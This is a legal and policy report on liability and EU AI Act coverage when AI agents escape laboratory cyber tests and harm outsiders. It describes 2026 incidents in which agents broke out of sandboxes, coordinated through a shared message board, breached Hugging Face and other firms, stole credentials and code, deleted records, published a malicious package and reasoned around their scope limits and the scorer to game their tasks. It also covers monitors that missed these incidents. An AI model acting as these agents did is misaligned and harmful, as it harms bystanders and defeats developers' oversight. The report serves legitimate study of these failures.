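# Liability and regulation when AI agents cause harm during a laboratory's internal tests

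## How laboratories test AI agents and how a test can harm outsiders

AI companies test their models before releasing them. For the most capable models, the tests now include attempts to break into computers, to find out whether the model could help a criminal do the same. The targets should be dummy computers, but by late August 2026, models from at least three companies had reached the open internet during tests and breached outside organisations, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). In July, for example, models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

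The legal position of a test that harms outsiders is unsettled. Legislators wrote most AI rules for products, so the duties tend to begin when a company offers a model to users. Other duties concern catastrophes much larger than a stolen database. Hacking statutes and negligence law deal with break-ins and carelessness, but legislators and judges developed them with human intruders and ordinary accidents in mind.

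### Agents and the ways of testing them

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or accounts. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives examples from office work, such as handling email, scheduling meetings and processing payments. The model itself only produces text. Software around it picks out the commands in that text, runs them and feeds the results back, and the model then writes its next command. This loop can continue for hours without human involvement.

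Testers look for prompts that make a chatbot produce harmful text, but with an agent they look for harmful actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that replies politely while it copies confidential data out through one of its tools. Because a single step may look innocent by itself, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends judging whole sequences of actions.

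From here on, "internal testing" covers capability evaluations, red-team exercises and training runs. A capability evaluation measures how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began evaluating hacking ability in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges and has since added harder sets. In a red-team exercise, people or other models look for ways to make the system fail. A training run changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt a very large number of tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

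This report counts training as testing because agents in training use the same kinds of tools and sandboxes as agents under evaluation, and can escape in the same way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports one case of unintended internet access during a training run in May, weeks before the breach. The difference could still matter in court, since a company can defend an evaluation as safety work, whereas a training run is how it makes its product.

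The developer's own staff do much of the testing, and outside evaluators do some of it. Anthropic hires partners such as Irregular, a security testing company, partly because they can build more varied test environments than it could alone and partly for an independent view. An "internal" test may well run on someone else's machines, but it is internal because the developer is having its own unreleased or unfiltered model examined. Governments also test models, as Britain does through the UK AI Security Institute, and a test that a state body runs on its own account is harder to call internal.

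### A cyber evaluation from task to score

The usual format for cybersecurity tests is a capture-the-flag challenge, borrowed from the training of human security experts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the evaluator gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine on the network. The model has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag by any method. Grading is easy because the model either has the flag or doesn't. But the company has also instructed an agent to attack something, which matters to the legal question of whose act a break-in was.

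During a test, the agent's commands run in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agent away from outside systems. Security companies have used sandboxes since well before AI agents existed, to open malicious software without letting it infect anything else. An AI agent's sandbox is seldom sealed completely, because it must receive commands from the model and send back results, and some tasks require the agent to download software.

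Next, the evaluator switches off some of the production safeguards, meaning the filters and refusals that protect a released model. Many of the filters are classifiers, separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs and block forbidden material such as attack code. With the safeguards on, a model given a hacking task would mostly refuse or get cut off, and the score would measure the safeguards rather than the model's ability. The developer wants to measure that ability because a user who got around the safeguards, or a thief who copied the model, could use it. OpenAI (2026) says it ran its July tests without production classifiers for this reason, to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities".

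Laboratories remove more safeguards for some tests than for others. The Claude models in the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring for misuse, but they kept their safety training. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which will comply with any request, and Anthropic sometimes tests with those. Anthropic wrote in a later assessment that it is standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the cyber safeguards of released models.

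Turning off the filters makes these tests less safe. Anthropic ran a released model's classifiers on the records of those three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. The company did this check itself, after the incidents, but the result is consistent with how the tests are set up. Without the filters, the main safeguards against a model attacking an outsider's server when instructed to attack are the sandbox and whatever restraint the model learned in training.

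Then the evaluator starts the runs, often hundreds or thousands of them. Anthropic's first search for problems covered 141,006 runs, and the ones that went wrong had each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. Each run leaves a transcript, a log of the model's reasoning, its commands and their results. No human team can read that much as it happens, so the developer relies on software to scan it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before the summer of 2026 the company watched some high-risk evaluations live but mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company has since added a monitor that can block a suspicious command before it runs, end the task and alert a person. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time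 it takes a person or program to notice a problem. In August, OpenAI's goal for alerting its safety teams was 30 minutes.

A test ends with a score, usually the share of tasks solved. ExploitGym, the test set OpenAI was using in July, has 898 tasks. Before that month, 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so the models together had solved at most 700, or 78%.

Companies base decisions on these test results. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, internal evaluations indicated that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. SecurityWeek reported that this finding, together with the Hugging Face breach,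 led OpenAI to pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks and hold back its largest planned training run. The tests are therefore useful to the public, which complicates any proposal to restrict them.

Test scores are less reliable than they look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. One response is to make tests more realistic. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues that evaluators have to get as close as possible to the real threat, which for certain models may mean controlled internet access. Other specialists see this as giving up the isolation that has protected bystanders for a generation.

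### Where harm to outsiders can arise

The simplest failure is a connection left open by mistake. In Anthropic's cases, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. An agent assigned to attack targets could therefore reach real companies after being told that everything around it was simulated. The realism of the tests made the problem worse, as one fictional target happened to share its name with a real website.

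In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the sandbox gave no direct access to the internet, and the agents got out by exploiting flaws in the surrounding software, including one that nobody had known about. The harm to a bystander may be the same, but a court may treat a company whose safeguards failed differently from one that forgot to block access.

A test can also cause harm without any barrier failing. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for one of its evaluations, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Badly made tasks add to the danger in any test. If the target is offline or the puzzle has no solution, agents often look for another way to succeed, which may take them outside the exercise. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable and to tell the model explicitly what it must leave alone.

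Late detection lets a small failure grow. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could go on. Anthropic's earliest known case dates from January 2026 but came to light in August, after the company's first search had missed it. Victims may also be slow to notice. When Anthropic disclosed its first three cases, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne suspects there are other victims nobody knows about. It's hard to say how many, but any that don't know an agent broke in will not sue.

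### Testing, internal deployment and release

Internal testing is easily confused with internal deployment and release. Internal deployment means that a developer uses its own model for real work inside the company, such as writing code or analysing data. An agent deployed this way is supposed to interact with the real world, unlike an agent in a sealed test. Release means making the model available to customers or the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, makes similar distinctions, with sections on research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. At the research stage, OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access, while employees who use a model after the first review can give it access to the internet and company systems, according to EconoTimes'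 *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

Most of the scholarship concerns internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry mainly about companies that hand their own research over to AI systems and then lose control of them, or that gain a great deal of power unobserved. They reviewed more than 20 legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that, in most cases, "deploy" could be read to cover more than public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, are less optimistic, citing unclear scope, assessments that cannot keep up with constantly changing systems, and regulators who cannot independently find out what a company is running.

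Rules on internal deployment may not all apply to tests. Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment from development, in which a system is "not yet operational", and a model under evaluation seems to belong in development. A statute that covers a model's "internal use" clearly covers an engineer who has it write software, but whether it covers a hacking exercise is debatable. The company is using the model in the everyday sense, to learn something, but its staff are studying the model rather than having it do work for the company. Some exercises are both tests and work. For example, Anthropic has its models probe the company's own sandboxes for weaknesses, which tests the models and is also useful security work.

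The point about visibility applies better to tests. A released model leaves traces in user complaints, outside research and press coverage, whereas a test leaves a transcript on a company's server. A tested model may also never be released, and so never face scrutiny at release. OpenAI described the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach as a research prototype that it had never meant to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, applies its risk assessments to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally". A prototype that stays in the laboratory is at best a borderline case under that wording.

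### Regulation and liability

Regulation, one of the two main legal tools for dealing with a dangerous activity, sets duties in advance. Kwon and Casper cite American nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and drug companies, which must submit their trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. In both industries, government oversight begins well before there is a product to sell. For AI, they find, the duties apply mainly from release, and Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management in the field as still voluntary. Not all AI companies object to more regulation. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

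Liability applies after harm has occurred. A harmed person or company, or a public authority, goes to court, and the court can order the defendant to pay or to change what it is doing. California's suit against OpenAI, which the state's attorney general announced in November 2026, seeks an order requiring safeguards. Liability can apply even if no legislator foresaw AI agents in sandboxes, but somebody must discover the harm, prove it and find the right defendant. Regulation does not require a victim, but the rule has to cover the activity and the regulator has to know about it. The two overlap, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

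A test that causes harm raises the questions of which rules, if any, apply when the model is neither on sale nor deployed, and who is liable for the harm. The agent has no money or legal standing. The developer chose the task and removed the filters, but it may never have told anyone to attack the organisation that was harmed. A contractor may have built the sandbox, another firm may have supplied the faulty software, and the victim may have left a weak password in place. After its own incidents, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It attributed this to the engineering custom of reviewing failures without assigning blame, but a court has to decide who is liable.

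## The incidents of 2026 and what the laboratories knew

Who is liable for a test that went wrong will depend largely on what the company knew beforehand, how soon it noticed the harm and how much damage its agents did. The Hugging Face breach is the best documented case. OpenAI published a technical report on it on August 26, 2026. On the same day METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, released an independent account (METR 2026). Two METR researchers wrote this account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026), with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the period under review and could remove any non-public information.

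### The test and the missing safeguards

ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to turn that weakness into a working attack. The agents were told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. Many agents therefore had an impossible task and days to look for a way around it.

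About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The agents lacked the production classifiers and the released products' system prompt, whose standing instructions include staying within bounds. They also lacked "auto-review", in which another model checks risky commands before they run.

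After the breach, OpenAI tested the effect of restoring the missing production prompt and surrounding software. It found that this could reduce the tendency to attack systems outside the exercise more than a hundredfold, though it calls the experiments preliminary. If the result holds up, it is awkward for OpenAI, because measuring a model's hacking ability doesn't obviously require removing the instruction to stay within bounds.

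### Warnings from April to early July

The incidents began in a shared internal service from which agents could download software packages. Agents first wrote a file of their own to it on April 20. On May 8, during a training run, an agent that needed documents it couldn't reach tried and failed to get onto the internet through the service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added to them, and the service became a message board for agents running in separate sandboxes.

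By May 26, agents had got onto the internet through the service. Around then, an internal team at OpenAI noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. Also on May 26, agents in an unrelated project, which had limited web access, found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository on the platform. This was more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI has no evidence that it led to the breach, and its report does not indicate that anyone spotted it at the time.

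On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. On June 27, a tool detected agents scanning the research network and raised an alert, after which on-call staff let the evaluation continue. That day, responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and established that the agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route to other machines.

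The agents' traffic then overloaded the service, which went down late on July 4. On July 5, responders investigating the outage found that agents had created their own account and installed add-ons that let them run commands. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the credentials, rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses it had found. On July 6 it reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

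According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. The repairs closed specific holes, but the restarted evaluation still gave persistent agents impossible tasks and access to a shared service. How much the company knew on July 7 depends on whether one counts the on-call staff and the team that had noticed the problem in May, or only the leaders.

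### The breach and its discovery

All times are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California.

- **July 7.** OpenAI starts several large ExploitGym experiments with tens of thousands of agents. The earliest runs that METR examined begin at about 21:00.
- **July 8.** Agents reach the public internet at 00:06, roughly three hours after those runs began. By the afternoon they have a new message board in the rebuilt service.
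- **July 9.** Agents take over a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was running online without a login. They also start storing files in an account at another company, using a password that had leaked earlier. OpenAI calls this company only "Organization 1".
- **July 10.** An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posts them to the board.
- **July 11.** At 04:38 one of Hugging Face's live systems returns internal data to an agent. At 16:07 an agent runs its own command there for the first time.
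- **July 12.** Less than 13 hours after that command, agents have administrator-level access to several clusters of Hugging Face machines.
- **July 13.** Agents copy private source code. Hugging Face locks out those still running and has Modal do the same.
- **July 16.** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible. It has already reported the matter to law enforcement.
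- **July 17.** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder reached any OpenAI data.
- **July 19.** A monitoring tool flags odd activity inside OpenAI, where agents running on a different unreleased model have regained administrator rights with material that the earlier agents left behind. About five and a half hours later, responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs.
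- **July 20.** OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and warns the company, which has already replaced two of them. The two companies compare notes, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved.
- **July 21.** OpenAI discloses the incident publicly.

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, the programmer Simon Willison highlights an exchange on July 20 in which OpenAI discovered, by trying to help Hugging Face, that its own agents had carried out the attack. The agents had first taken data from Hugging Face nine days earlier.

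Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis. In OpenAI's log, about 44 hours passed between the first leak of data and the copying of the source code. These figures for the attack's length differ a little, probably because the two companies chose different starting points.

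At around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. OpenAI noticing the attack was not what stopped them. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs, which suggests that the damage could have been greater.

During those days the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging. They also took rows from private datasets and a 731-megabyte file from a user's account, and copied some private data into public repositories. Agents changed one private code repository, but the change never reached the live product. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets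 that its users download. The company published this before it knew who the attacker was and while it was still checking whether customers' or partners' data had been affected.

METR found that agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face lay outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Most carried on, typically on the grounds that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. At least one refused to take part. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes another that avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

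OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR gives more weight to another motive, learning how the automatic scorer worked in order to deceive it. Agents had already worked out how to generate the flags but assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. It did neither, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks without breaking into Hugging Face. In both explanations, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and no human had asked for the break-in.

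### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own records on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by July 24. It began notifying the affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. A fourth incident followed on September 9. All four took place in environments built by the same partner, and in every case the agent worked alone.

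Anthropic said that four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. The agents could not reach their fictional target, so they attacked a real company with the same name, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that the model had also deleted records, which its July account had not mentioned. The model's reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real and attacked it anyway.

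Claude Mythos 5 harmed organisations it had not sought out. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then reasoned its way to the false conclusion that the internet was simulated.

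In another case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the fourth and oldest case, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

Anthropic traces all of this to the open internet connection, which it says neither it nor its partner knew about until July. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic concedes that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

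In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since Claude had believed it was in a simulation. But by September it had concluded that the models read the evidence selectively and pursued their tasks recklessly. Researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 case from various points with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the copy was a simulation.

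This revision may matter in court, because a contractor's wiring mistake is a different kind of fault from giving attack tasks to a model known to act recklessly. Anthropic writes that it had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. It also says that its checks before release did not indicate anything this severe.

### Other cases

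In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). California's complaint against the company alleges more than 80 losses of control.

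Meta and Google have confirmed similar events in tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's model broke into three companies, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported its own case, in which the internet access was deliberate.

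Testing and ordinary internal use are harder to tell apart in a group of cases that Anthropic disclosed on October 9. During evaluations and everyday work inside the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). No one was testing hacking in that case, and the harm was misleading a public body rather than breaking into its systems.

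The table covers the cases with the most detail.

| Case | What was running | Outsider affected | Harm | Who detected it | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI cyber evaluation | Hugging Face and some users; a Modal customer; a user of "Organization 1" | Stolen credentials, private data and source code | Hugging Face; OpenAI identified its own role a week later | 9 days to the victim, 10 to the public |
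| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic cyber evaluation | A company with the fictional target's name | Stolen credentials and data; deleted records | Anthropic, in July | At most 4 months |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic cyber evaluation | 15 systems, one at a security company | Malicious package; stolen credentials | Anthropic, in July; PyPI had removed the package automatically | At most 4 months |
| Anthropic research model | Anthropic cyber evaluation | One company | Break-in to a web application | Anthropic, in July | At most 4 months |
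| Claude Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic cyber evaluation | Outside organisations | Break-in | Anthropic, in August | About 8 months |
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI agent | Australian government | Breach with minor direct effects | The government learned of it only in September | June to September |
| Philadelphia police, July | Claude, in an evaluation or internal use | City police | False tip | Anthropic | About 2 months |

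### Foreseeability, detection and loss

OpenAI can reasonably argue that nobody could have predicted the details of the July breach. It describes the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. It had fixed the flaws it knew about, and the agents then escaped through another that had been unknown to everyone, including the software's maker.

But foreseeability seldom requires predicting the exact route. Agents given impossible tasks had been attacking the same service since May, and some had reached the internet through it. OpenAI itself says that "reward hacking", in which a model earns its score by an unintended method, is a long-standing problem found in all current frontier models. Outside OpenAI, METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concluded that agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had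 the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. That finding concerned internal deployment and did not predict attacks on bystanders, so it helps a claimant less than OpenAI's own alerts do.

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own retrospective estimate, but it suggests that OpenAI could have had the means to prevent the breach.

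The evidence against Anthropic is weaker on this point. Nothing it has published shows that its staff noticed the open connection before July. However, it had accumulated transcripts, some from as early as January, that would have revealed the problem to anyone who read them.

Detection was poor everywhere except at Hugging Face, whose own AI-assisted monitoring picked up the intrusion. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic caught a break-in while it was happening. After the January case came to light, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review more closely, and Claude found nothing else as serious. Some doubt remains about using models to judge models. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read the model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from that reasoning that the environment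 was simulated.

The companies' accounts describe stolen data and extensive cleanup but don't put a price on either. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. Safety filters on commercial AI models blocked analysis of the attack records because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face's staff ran an open model on their own computers. Hugging Face has asked for the agents' traces and $100 million of computing power, but that figure is not a measurement of its loss, and a court would want to see the costs behind it.

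### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI was slow to give details. Fortune (2026) reported that two days after the first disclosure, its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions, saying the investigation was continuing. The technical report came five weeks later. It does not name the people who approved the restart on July 7 or describe what they had been told about the message board, which are probably the facts a claimant would most want. It also does not identify "Organization 1".

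The independent investigation doesn't fill these gaps. OpenAI and the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, agreed to leave out the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. The investigators could not run the research prototype, which OpenAI had locked away. They estimate that they saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read it. They used about $400,000 worth of computing on this analysis in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI provided the computing for free, along with the transcripts. A victim who sued could not count on getting either.

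Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 case but withheld the others to protect the affected organisations, which it has not named. It has also signed an agreement that gives METR access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR's terms at OpenAI were narrower, and its review there covered June 26 to July 13. An internal team had first seen agents on the internet a month before that period began.

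## Whether the EU AI Act covers tests before release

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It grew out of product safety law, so most of its duties begin when a company supplies a product. If the Act covers a test, the developer may have to assess the risks and report serious incidents, and the authorities can fine it for failing to do so. The Act does not provide compensation for victims, who have to seek damages under other laws.

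Whether the EU AI Act covers a test before release depends on how several definitions and exceptions interact, and Kwon and Casper describe key boundaries as untested. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the Act covers much of companies' internal use of their own models, but probably not the testing that comes before that use.

### What brings a model within the Act

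Article 2 of the EU AI Act lists who the Act applies to. It covers AI developers mainly as "providers", companies that develop a system or model and then either place it on the market or put the system into service under their own name. Placing on the market means first making the system or model available in the Union as a commercial activity, even for free. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, either to a customer or "for own use in the Union", for the purpose the provider intended.

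The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A system is the whole working arrangement, such as an agent made up of a model and its tools. Article 2 covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market, while it also covers systems that a provider puts into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before market placement. OpenAI described the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach as a research prototype, so on these definitions alone the Act did not regulate the model.

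The Act can apply to a provider of any nationality, but only if the provider supplies the system or model in the Union or somebody uses the system or its output there. Suppose an agent running in California breaks into a company in Paris. The damage is in the Union, but it is hard to argue that stolen credentials are output "used in the Union" when the agent is using them from California.

### The exclusion for testing

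Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The activity must still comply with other Union law, so data protection law, for instance, applies to a test in which an agent copies personal data. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

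The Act excludes "any" research, testing or development activity before an AI system or model is placed on the market or put into service. That wording seems broad enough to cover evaluations, red-team exercises and training runs. Pistillo thinks it unclear whether the exclusion covers every stage of development or only some, but accepts that work before any kind of deployment arguably falls outside the Act.

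The end of the exclusion is easier to dispute, because developers often start using a model before they finish testing it. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo quotes, describes deploying several snapshots of the model for "provisional internal use and evaluation" during late-stage training. If internal use counts as putting a system into service, the exclusion could end months before the public release. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test in January 2026. If Anthropic's staff in Europe had already been using that version, a regulator could argue that the exclusion had ended before the test. Anthropic could answer that each snapshot is a separate system, or that the version under test was not the one in use.

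### Whether an escape counts as real-world testing

Article 3(57) of the Act defines testing in real-world conditions more narrowly than the ordinary sense of "real world", which would include an agent's attack on live companies. The definition covers only a provider's temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment", to gather data and verify that the system conforms to the Act.

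The agents in the 2026 incidents left the simulated environment, but the tests otherwise fit little of the Act's definition of "testing in real-world conditions". The agents' developers wanted to measure hacking ability in a closed exercise, and did not plan to collect data from real companies or check compliance with EU law. Breaking into computers is also hardly the intended purpose of a general-purpose model. A regulator could argue that the phrase should have its everyday meaning in Article 2(8), since bystanders need protection whether or not the developer meant to involve them. That aim is reasonable, but a court would have to set aside the definition that legislators wrote for this phrase.

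Even if the argument succeeded, it might achieve little, because the detailed rules for such testing are in Article 60 of the EU AI Act, which covers only "high-risk" systems. The Act identifies these mainly by their use, such as law enforcement or border control, or by the regulated product they belong to. A general-purpose model on a hacking exercise doesn't obviously fall into either group.

Article 60's rules for real-world tests still offer a useful contrast with the 2026 tests. Before testing, the provider must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval, although in many cases silence for 30 days counts as approval. The people involved must give informed consent. Qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last up to six months, with one extension of the same length. If a serious incident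 occurs, the provider must report it and either fix the problem at once or suspend or end the test. Inspectors may visit unannounced.

Article 60 also makes the provider liable for any damage the test causes, but only "under applicable Union and national liability law". A victim would therefore still need a claim under some other law.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 141*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, these rules are meant to speed up the development of high-risk systems while protecting the individuals affected. Legislators had planned trials in mind, such as a company testing a border-control system on consenting travellers, which requires approval. If a company's hacking agent escapes by accident, the company has probably broken no rule in Article 60. Giving the agent internet access deliberately wouldn't necessarily change this. The UK AI Security Institute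 deliberately connected its agent to the internet, but a similar test in the EU would fall outside the definition unless the tester was checking conformity with the Act.

A regulator could also argue from the end of the definition. Real-world testing does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service if the tester meets the conditions of Article 60 or those for an "AI regulatory sandbox", which is a supervised programme run by a public authority and is unrelated to the sandboxes that hold agents. This seems to imply that real-world testing without approval might count as putting the system into service. However, the argument works only for a test that fits the rest of the definition, and an accidental escape does not.

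### The exemption for scientific research

Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models that a company "specifically developed" and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Unlike the testing exclusion, this exemption continues after the system is in use. A company might invoke it for a prototype it never meant to sell.

Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly. "Specifically" and "sole" together suggest that the company must have built the system for scientific research and must use it for nothing else. This reading is supported by Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, another part of the preamble, under which any other system used in research remains subject to the Act. The recital treats "product-oriented" research separately, exempting it only until the resulting system reaches the market or goes into service. A model that helps a company build its next commercial model would be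 doing product-oriented research, and so would not qualify as purely scientific.

The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which similarly distinguishes scientific research from product research. In REACH, scientific research is experimentation "under controlled conditions" with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product research includes developing a product or scaling up its manufacture in a pilot plant. Under guidance from the European Chemicals Agency, conditions are controlled when procedures are in place to minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment.

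Pistillo takes two criteria from this, the scale of the research and its purpose. A "model organism", which safety researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour in isolation, would satisfy both. So would a model built only to study how neural networks compute. But a new training method for patching weaknesses in current AI systems would count as product research.

The analogy has limits, and Pistillo concedes several of them. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous, yet it is clearly used for science. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, and does not mention scale, so a developer would presumably prefer to cite that description. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a discovery made with no product in mind may be used in the next commercial model.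 There is no obvious equivalent of one tonne for an AI model.

OpenAI's prototype would have trouble meeting either criterion. Its trained persistence and teamwork would be valuable in a product, and the July tests were large. The breach is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chemicals guidance is concerned with whether precautions were in place, and OpenAI had some, though they failed. But even if the prototype doesn't qualify as scientific research, the testing exclusion still exempts product-oriented tests until the company puts the system into service.

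### Own use inside the company

The best argument that the Act covers unreleased models starts from the words "for own use" in Article 3(11), which defines putting into service. The Act does not define "supply", which is also part of that definition, but other EU product laws treat it as making something available. On that reading, a developer puts a system into service when it gives an internal coding agent to employees at its European office. The definition of an AI system is not limited to systems with outside users.

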